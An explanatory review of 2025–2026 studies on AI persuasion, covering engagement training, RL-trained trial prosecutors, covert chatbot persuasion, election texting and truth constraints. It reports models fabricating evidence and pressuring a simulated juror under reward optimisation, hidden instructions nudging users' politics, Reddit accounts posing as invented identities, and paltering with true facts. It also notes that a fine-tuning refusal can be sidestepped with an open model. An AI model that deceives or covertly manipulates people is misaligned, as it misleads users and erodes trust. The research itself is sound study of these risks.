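Most of the models' competitive success seems to have had causes other than harmful content, judging by the figures from El and Zou, who describe such content as a tradeoff for that success. Text feedback raised the share of Llama's sales pitches flagged for misrepresentation by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each of those additional pitches had gone from a 50% chance of winning to a certain win, they would have added only 0.16 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. By the same calculation, harmful content accounts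 for at most 1.6 of the 4.9 points that Llama gained in elections and 1.7 of the 7.5 that Qwen gained on social media.

The rest must come from changes that GPT-4o did not flag. Some may be harmless, such as livelier wording. Others may be exaggerations too vague to flag, such as one pitch's mention of "high-quality materials", which El and Zou consider potentially misleading but not strictly false. Speeches that were already populist may also have become more populist.

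The one test on real people gave a similar result. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. At the rate in the table, only about one of those 49 pitches would have contained a flagged misrepresentation, so people must have preferred the trained model's pitches mostly for other reasons. The 925 choices come from only 38 people judging the same 49 products, so the result is less certain than El and Zou's statistical test implies.

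Real people have not judged the campaign speeches or the social media posts. The participants saw only the two pitches, so they could not spot invented details. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might make training on real users less harmful. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a January 2026 commentary, calls the small number of AI personas a significant limitation.

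Audiences don't always favor false messages. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), a comment writer trained on the most-liked comments scored 7.25 on a measure of engagement, compared with 2.20 for one trained on random comments. But a writer trained to deny climate change scored 1.91, compared with 3.23 for one trained to accept it. Training on extreme denial raised the score only to 2.37.

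### Stronger training, more fabrication

A later experiment found much larger harms. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models to act as prosecutors in trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrications easier to spot than in an open-ended argument. A simulated juror reported how strongly it favored conviction after each of three rounds, and the model was rewarded for the total increase, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

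With a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, the 8-billion-parameter model's average shift grew from 37 to 86 points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also began to press the juror directly, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". By the end of training, the models used false information in nearly all trials with the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials with a juror who started at 50%.

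Training probably explains much of the difference from El and Zou's results. Their writers made one pass through a set of winning messages, most of them accurate. Wei's models used reinforcement learning, so they could keep finding new ways to move the juror and build on whatever worked. Logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward didn't favor them over fabrication.

Telling the model which strategies were off limits helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Penalizing each forbidden strategy in the reward worked better and cut the use of these strategies by more than half, but it also limited the gains in persuasion. The juror's belief shift grew by only about a quarter during training, compared with 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one without the penalty, though the comparison is rough because the runs used different prompts.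 The same AI model played the juror, assigned the penalties and counted the forbidden strategies afterwards, so the reduction may partly reflect forbidden strategies that the model failed to detect.

Training the prosecutors to recognize fabricated claims made them almost perfect at it, but they still used about as many forbidden strategies as before. A model that can identify a false claim when asked may still make one.

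Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested a trained message writer on real readers in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They first trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text, and then on a collection of persuasive arguments. A third stage trained it to prefer arguments that had persuaded people over less persuasive arguments for the same claim. In a survey of 835 Americans, the second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and the third added almost nothing (0.03). Training a model to prefer more persuasive arguments therefore doesn't guarantee that it will write more persuasively. However, GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones in this survey, so the survey may have been poor at detecting persuasion.

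### Products trained on real responses

Advertising platforms already train message writers on what real audiences do. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. Meta trained a reward model to predict which of two ads would get more clicks, using pairs of past ads that differed only in their wording. It then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for length because AdLlama tended to write ads that were too long.

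In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers in 2024, those using AdLlama got clicks on about 3.3% of views, compared with about 3.1% for those using a model that imitated selected ads. They also created 18.5% more ad variations. The main results cover clicks and the number of ads and variations, but not the ads' accuracy. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) sets a similar objective for online shops, which is to maximize the click rate of the generated text minus that of the text a person wrote for the same product.

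OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on campaign speeches, although it accepted the sales pitches and social media posts. A campaign can get around this obstacle by training an open model, as El and Zou did.

Jiang and colleagues suggest using their method for public awareness campaigns, such as those on vaccination. Advertisers choose which of AdLlama's suggestions to run, and a health agency could likewise reject a misleading draft. But a click shows only that a message caught someone's attention. The agency would need separate evidence that readers understood the message and that it hadn't made them angrier at people who refuse the vaccine.

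## How AI persuasion performs against experts and in ordinary use

The value of a persuasion-tuned assistant depends on whom it would replace and whether people will talk to it. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well AI persuades. In one, AI models changed more minds than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In the other, a chatbot added political arguments to people's everyday conversations for eight weeks and hardly changed their views.

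### Against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a model. The persuasive effects, in points, were:

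| Persuader | Preparation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 8 more hours of research, plus two sessions studying the AI | 9.7 |
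| AI models | A prompt | 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. The coaching tool then let them talk to the AI, read its prompt, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but in a direct comparison they improved by only 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length.

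AI was also better at converting opponents. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. This is less encouraging for an accuracy constraint than the team's 2025 result, in which inaccurate claims added almost nothing to persuasion. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, deleting them makes the message less persuasive unless the assistant can find true ones to replace them.

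The fourth experiment tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The canvassers also had to type their appeals and might do better in speech.

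Most of the effect on attitudes disappeared. In September 2026, the team contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later.

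### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these participants had agreed to a conversation and received money for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a platform resembling ChatGPT, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for at least a few weeks, the team randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

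- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the talk had already turned to something like jobs, taxes or automation.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

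The team measured attitudes on a five-point scale. The middle column below converts the results to a 0–100 scale so that they are comparable with those of Hackenburg's team:

| | Effect in standard deviations | Approximate points out of 100 | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 | 1 pp (within margin of error) |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 12 | 21 pp |

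The overt conversation shifted people's views about as much as AI did in the contest with debaters. The two studies therefore give similar estimates of how persuasive a chatbot can be once someone discusses a policy with it, but they differ in how often such discussions happen.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it relates to many everyday topics. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. The team then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on its home page, for all three groups. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, and the topic came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

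The hidden instruction had a weak effect only partly because some people never heard the intended argument. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected attitudes only by exposing people to that argument, its average effect on the people it reached was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is a fifth of the overt conversation's effect.

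The covert arguments were also short and appeared in the middle of a discussion of something else. The AI wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Repetition didn't make up for this. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument later heard it 2.4 times as often as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but their views moved no further.

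A pilot on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle, since a hidden instruction can work reasonably well when the user is already discussing the subject. The team gave people an incentive to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to defend social media's effects on mental health. This chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

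Users noticed the covert persuasion somewhat. They were 0.13 standard deviations more likely than the control group to say that the platform was trying to persuade them and 0.11 less willing to keep using it, although they didn't use it less during the study. The overt chatbot was far more obvious. People rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them and 1.28 higher on bias than the control group rated a chat about autumn. A company could make covert persuasion stronger by raising the subject more often or arguing harder, but more users would probably notice.

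The study may understate what a determined company could do, because the team used only a restrained prompt and did not train the model to persuade. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, so the same method would probably have less effect on abortion or in a presidential election.

### Election experiments in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested overt persuasion in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish national elections. They randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in their country's election. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds.

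*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters in the United States 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. According to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, the pro-Harris chatbot won over one in 21 people who had not supported her, and the pro-Trump chatbot won over one in 35 who had not supported him. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were larger, at around ten percentage points, as Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* reports. The US effect may have been smaller because most Americans had made up their minds about Donald Trump years earlier. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

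Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that researchers told the chatbots to be positive, respectful and fact-focused, and that the chatbots seemed to move opponents more than people who already agreed. A chatbot can therefore persuade opponents while being courteous. We don't know whether a ruder chatbot would have persuaded more people, because every chatbot had the same instruction.

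The chatbots were also instructed to be truthful, but they still made false claims. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, chatbots supporting the more right-wing candidate made more of them. Two rival campaigns could therefore give the same model the same instruction and mislead voters to different degrees. An average accuracy score would hide this difference, so a campaign would need to test the model on the position it will argue for.

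### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used chatbots like these in 2026, mostly by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) explains that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. The texting company Convos advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. It worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026.

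Campaigns load the chatbots with approved material and use them to persuade voters and to record what voters care about, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them although he wanted to restrict new data centers and described himself as "personally pretty against AI". He told CBS News that the chatbots were another way to make people feel listened to.

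In two reported cases, few voters replied to AI-backed texts. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor sent such texts to 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The company Vector Political told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (about 1%). It also said that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Vector's figures are consistent with each other if it counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. All of these figures come from organizations that sell or use the technology.

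None of them shows how many votes changed. Taylor won easily, but without a control group we can't tell whether the chatbot helped. A rough calculation suggests its effect was small. It would have gained her about 480 votes if it had won over one in 21 of the people who replied, as the pro-Harris chatbot did, and about 2,100 if it had matched the 21-point shift from the overt conversation about basic income.

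Ordinary text messages could do as well as the chatbot. Texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. At that rate, plain reminders to 1.1 million supporters would bring out 2,750 extra voters. Converting an opponent's voter changes the margin by two votes instead of one, but it isn't clear that the chatbot has this advantage, since its targets were undecided.

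Chatbots also carry risks that reminders don't. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win organizes for progressive campaigns, told NPR that a chatbot could give voters false information, or that someone could goad it into saying horrific things in the candidate's voice. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant.

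### Persuasive skill or attention?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI has had no visible persuasive effect outside experiments. Midterm campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats did about four points better than polls predicted in key races. Tadepalli also cites covert influence operations run with ChatGPT from Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

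The polling evidence is weak because advertisements made with AI are still advertisements, not conversations, and a larger swing to Democrats could easily hide a small gain for Republicans. The influence operations are better evidence, but they failed to attract an audience, so they don't show how persuasive their messages would have been if they had.

That is close to Tadepalli's explanation that people in experiments volunteer their attention, while a canvasser has to win it at the door. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments guarantee that people receive the message and measure only whether they accept it. In ordinary use, people rarely receive the message. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only 0.51%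 of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms, were about elections or voting.

One field test in which AI did persuade people supports this explanation. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. Getting readers' attention was not a problem, because they had asked for arguments. But some accounts used invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor, so the result is a poor guide to what an honest assistant would achieve.

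Linch nevertheless places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader, because Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, and AI lacks some of the skills this requires, including capturing attention. For a communicator, the disagreement is mostly about how to define persuasion, since either way a chatbot that argues brilliantly is of little use with people who won't reply.

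Suppose that 1% of the people on a mailing list start a conversation. Replacing an elite debater with AI raises the effect on those people from 8.3 to 12.9 points, which raises the list's average by 0.05 points. Getting another 1% to talk to the AI raises the average by 0.13 points.

### What a communicator can expect

A written message may therefore do more than a chatbot for the congestion-charge campaigner. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word AI message moved people by 6.1 points. If a tenth of the commuters on her list read her letter and it works equally well, average support across the list rises by 0.6 points. If 1% of them talk to a chatbot and it moves them by 12.9 points, average support rises by only 0.13 points. The actual numbers depend on her list, but with these effects the chatbot would have to reach nearly half as many people as the letter to do as well.

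A chatbot makes more sense where people come to talk, such as on the campaign's website just before a vote. She might expect a shift of around 10 points there, perhaps less if visitors care more about driving than the participants did about their assigned policies. Judging by the follow-up survey, only about 2 points of that would remain by the following year.

Covert use offers the least. Suppose the city already runs a chatbot for bus times and parking, and instructs it to add arguments for the charge without telling users. Based on the basic-income experiment, the chatbot might move its users by about 1 point over eight weeks, and by less if they already have firm views. Some users would also start to see a public information service as biased, and the city would face a scandal if anyone published the instruction.

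On the earlier estimate, removing false claims from a highly persuasive chatbot might reduce its effect by about 2 points per conversation. If only 1% of the list talks to it, the average loss across the list is 0.02 points, which no campaign would notice. But everyone receives the opening text, so if it calls drivers selfish, the 99% who never reply will have read the insult and none of the arguments. Accuracy reduces persuasion most on the website, where every visitor has chosen to talk, but a false claim there would mislead those same visitors, and most of them wouldn't notice it.

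## Requiring a persuasive model to use only true claims

Going by the estimate from the Hackenburg team's data, deleting the false claims from a highly persuasive conversation might make it about 2 points less persuasive. But a campaigner would more likely tell the model in advance to use only true claims, which would change its arguments from the start. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Their models argued both for and against conspiracy theories, so the results also show whether requiring accuracy reduces persuasion more when the conclusion is false.

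### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The method comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They suspected that earlier debunking attempts had failed because believers in conspiracy theories differ in what they believe and why, so a standard rebuttal misses the evidence that convinced a particular person. A language model can draw on information about almost any topic and answer the evidence the person brings up. According to Bonnefon and Bago's summary in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a brief conversation reduced belief by 20% on average among more than 2,000 believers, and the effect lasted at least two months.

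Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later tried the method on 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The Anti-Defamation League's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that the conversations durably reduced belief in the theories and also made participants view Jews more favorably. The League, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study. Correcting a false belief about a group can therefore improve feelings toward it, although this experiment did not examine hostility between political camps.

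### The same model on both sides

In the first three experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The team kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, and participants rated the theory again.

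The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the model to lie, and the results were similar. In the third experiment, the prompt told standard GPT-4o to use every persuasive tool it had "without lying or inventing evidence". The team also had an automated fact-checker score the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. For standard GPT-4o, the results were:

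| | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief, lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Change in belief, true claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Average accuracy of claims, lying allowed | 77 | 89 |
| Average accuracy of claims, true claims only | 90 | 91 |

The constraint reduced the debunking effect by about 2 points, which is within the margin of error, and the promoting effect by more than 7. The debunking model had made few false claims, while the promoting model had relied on them much more. GPT-4o could evidently distinguish many of its false claims from true ones, since a few sentences in the prompt were enough to remove them. The prosecutors that Wei's team trained could also recognize fabrications but kept making them, probably because their training rewarded whatever persuaded the juror.

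The loss of 2 points matches the estimate from the Hackenburg data, but the match may be a coincidence. The second and third experiments recruited different people, so the comparison between them is not randomized. They also had no control group, so the figures are changes from before the conversation to after it. Because the comparison prompt explicitly allowed lying, the table probably overstates how much the constraint would change an assistant with no instruction about honesty.

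Permission to lie helped GPT-4o promote conspiracy theories, but an instruction to make up evidence did not help Llama 405B argue for British policies. This is partly because Llama barely followed the instruction, and partly because an advocate can usually find facts to support a policy but few to support a false theory. The congestion-charge campaigner can also rely on facts if she says the drive will be 4 minutes shorter. An accuracy requirement will hinder her more if she wants commuters to believe it will be 15 minutes shorter.

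### Refusals and weaker arguments

The constraint also made the model less likely to promote conspiracy theories when assigned to, which it tried to do in only about 85% of those conversations. In many of the others, it began arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. These failed attempts lowered belief in the theory by 14.4 points on average, about as much as deliberate debunking.

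A rough calculation separates the effect of weaker arguments from that of refusals and reversals. If 15% of the conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and all conversations together raised it by an average of 4.6, the other 85% must have raised it by about 8 points on average. The drop from 11.9 to 8 reflects weaker arguments, and the drop from 8 to 4.6 reflects refusals and reversals. Weaker arguments therefore account for a little over half of the reduction.

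Another of the team's comparisons fits this estimate. On theories the model was willing to argue either way, promoting moved people 3.2 points less than debunking did. The paper also reports that the constraint cut the promoting effect by 67% in conversations where the model complied, but a cut of that size would leave about 4 points in those conversations and only about 1 point overall, which does not fit the paper's other figures.

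Someone who wants to stop a chatbot from spreading conspiracy theories benefits both when the model refuses to argue for them and when its arguments are weaker. Someone campaigning for a congestion charge is affected only by the weaker arguments, because a model has no reason to refuse to defend the charge.

### Misleading people with true claims

Even when told to use only true claims, GPT-4o made people more likely to believe conspiracy theories, using claims that scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy. Among the conversations in which it promoted a theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 9.7 points in the second experiment and 8.2 in the third. Participants chose their own theories, so this quarter may contain more theories with some truth to them, but the model clearly did not need false claims to raise belief.

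The model was probably paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Suppose its task is to convince someone that the United States faked the moon landings. It can write that the government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, that officials have lied about other secret programmes, and that NASA apparently erased its original tapes of the Apollo 11 moonwalk. All of this is true, but the person would draw a different conclusion if they also knew that good copies of the broadcast survive and that NASA reused many old tapes to save money.

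*Machine Bullshit* (2025) distinguishes paltering from three other ways a model can disregard the truth. *Unverified claims* are confident assertions without evidence, *weasel words* are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, and *empty rhetoric* is fluent text without substance. A fact-checker can catch many unverified claims but will usually pass paltering, weasel words and empty rhetoric, because they contain either true statements or nothing definite enough to check.

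An assistant can therefore meet an accuracy requirement at one level and fail it at another. *Claim-level accuracy* is the share of individual statements that are true. *Argument-level accuracy* is whether someone who believed all of those statements would understand the subject correctly. The automated fact-checker measured only claim-level accuracy, because it checked each claim without the context that can make a true claim misleading.

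### Measuring how models slant true facts

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured distortion at the level of the argument. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an institution wants something from a person, such as a bank that wants a customer to invest. Each scenario comes with six facts, three that favor the institution's goal and three that weigh against it, all true within the scenario. A model summarizes them once as a neutral assistant and once as an employee whose institution wants, for example, more people to sign up. Nobody tells it to mislead. The researchers then compare the two summaries in five ways:

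- *Selection* is the share of favorable facts that the summary includes minus the share of adverse facts.
- *Emphasis* compares how much text the summary devotes to each side.
- *Ordering* is how often a favorable fact comes before an adverse one.
- *Specificity* is whether the summary drops numbers that were in the facts.
- *Framing* is whether the wording flatters the favorable facts or softens the adverse ones, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900".

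Suppose the campaigner's assistant has three facts for the charge and three against, and its letter includes all three favorable facts but only one of the others. The letter's selection score is 3/3 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the assistant's neutral summary includes all six facts, it scores 0, so the goal of persuading has shifted selection by 0.67.

The models almost never did this. The table gives the shift for three of the 12 model versions tested, where 0 means that the goal made no difference:

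| | Selection | Emphasis | Ordering | Specificity | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek v4 with reasoning | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The models mostly kept adverse facts but put them later and described them more gently. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest selection score of the 12 models, left out only about one extra adverse fact in every 11 scenarios. DeepSeek v4 slanted its summaries more when it reasoned before answering, but reasoning had no consistent effect on the Qwen models.

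Selective use of true facts is probably a much bigger problem in open conversation than in the summaries *JANUS* tested. A model asked to summarize six facts has an obvious reason to mention all six, but a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory or a congestion charge picks from everything in its training data, and nobody expects it to list the facts on the other side. *JANUS* also doesn't test whether the slanted summaries changed readers' beliefs, and an AI model judged the framing.

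People disagree about what is misleading, too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), raters identified misleading statements in conversations, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.36. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. A developer who penalized a model for misleading statements would therefore be training it on inconsistent labels.

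A rule that is easier to check might require the model to mention the strongest evidence against its own case. The campaigner's letter would then have to include the £1,300 a year. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did not test such a rule, so its effect on persuasion is unknown. It would probably reduce persuasion by more than the 2 points that honest debunkers lost, since the model would have to volunteer reasons to disagree.

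### Will newer models promote a false theory?

In the fourth experiment, the team replaced GPT-4o with four newer models from different developers and again allowed them to lie. When the prompt told them to promote the conspiracy theory, three mostly complied, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it. OpenAI's standard safeguards had not stopped GPT-4o from promoting it, so a developer can evidently change this behaviour from one model generation to the next.

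In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues report similar differences between developers on more extreme subjects, such as radicalization. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on these topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. These results don't transfer directly, because a model that refuses to promote extremism may still promote a conspiracy theory.

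Open models seem more compliant. In a five-week course project in January 2026, Begmuratov asked four of them to argue for 100 conspiracy claims, and they tried in 85% to 100% of cases. Small models were also less likely to refuse harmful requests in Uzbek than in better-resourced languages. Anyone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can use such a model without the accuracy instruction, so a prompt-level constraint only helps with communicators who adopt it or whose provider imposes it.

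These tests all date from early 2026 or before, and refusal rates can change with each release. A refusal policy also requires the model to detect that a conclusion is false. It can do that for a well-known conspiracy theory, but it will rarely flag a misleading claim about local traffic.

### What listeners notice and repeat

In the first two experiments, people who heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger, said they learned more new information, and found it more collaborative than people who heard it argue against one. Their trust in AI also rose more. The accuracy constraint shrank some of these differences but did not remove them. Across all four experiments, according to the abstract, people rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. A developer who used such ratings as a reward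 would therefore be rewarding the model for misleading people.

Part of the difference may be because participants had picked a theory they half believed, and a chatbot that adds intriguing evidence for it is probably more enjoyable to talk to than one that argues against it.

In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after talking with the chatbot. Debunking greatly improved the posts, while promoting the theory had little effect on them. People may be reluctant to endorse a conspiracy theory in public even when they privately find it more plausible. If so, the damage from a misleading chatbot would spread less easily than the benefit from an honest one. However, the posts were mock ones that nobody else would see.

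The effects of misleading conversations were also reversible. After the study, participants who had heard a chatbot argue for a theory talked to a second chatbot that corrected the first, and they typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The second chatbot had the full transcript of the earlier conversation and the misleading model's instructions. Outside an experiment, a fact-checker would seldom have either, and many people would never see the correction.

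People may not learn to distrust a misleading assistant unless they find out that its answers were wrong. Jones's team had participants discuss five questions on subjects such as physics and probability with an AI adviser that was always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one.

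Jones and colleagues also found that arguing for the truth made an adviser more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their answer. That fits the conspiracy experiments, which recruited people who were unsure and found no consistent advantage for the truth unless the prompt required accurate claims. Undecided voters are similarly unsure, and they rarely get feedback either. For example, a commuter won't find out whether the traffic forecast was right until long after the vote.

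### When few facts are available

A chatbot limited to true claims might have little to say soon after a shocking event, when rumors spread and investigators have released few facts. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested debunking chatbots 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 after the first event and 1,042 after the second, were Americans who held a conspiratorial belief about the event.

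The debunking chatbot lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump study and 7.5 in the Kirk study, compared with a group that debated cats and dogs with an AI. A third group read a list of 15 sourced facts about the event. The chatbot lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, so the list had little effect. Accurate information seems to have helped mainly when the chatbot connected it to each person's doubts.

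Because almost nothing was known about the man who shot Trump, the share of the chatbot's sentences that relied on facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It spent more of the conversation urging people to wait for evidence, pointing them to credible sources and asking questions. An accurate chatbot can therefore still persuade by admitting what nobody knows yet. But it might also talk people out of a suspicion that later proves correct, and the researchers note that some unfolding events could turn out to be real conspiracies.

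In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model generated the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before the shooting. An instruction to use only true claims would not have prevented this, because nothing available to the model showed that its information was out of date. The instruction discourages deliberate falsehoods, but to prevent mistakes like this one, the developer also has to give the model current information, for example through web search.

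The team also checked whether debunking made people more skeptical about the next event. Two months after the Trump study, participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. But the Kirk conversations did not detectably change beliefs about a church shooting that happened soon afterwards, so any general skepticism the chatbot teaches is weak.

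### When listeners think the chatbot is biased

An accurate chatbot can also fail to persuade because people distrust whoever built it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The model tried to change their minds and had instructions not to fabricate evidence.

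Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward the other party's views. The strongest warning also described the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Without a warning, people's agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception from 34% to 22%. A general warning that AI can be biased, without naming a side, made no detectable difference.

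Participants who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that the warning made them treat the conversation as a partisan dispute. The warning's effect was about as large among weak partisans as among strong ones.

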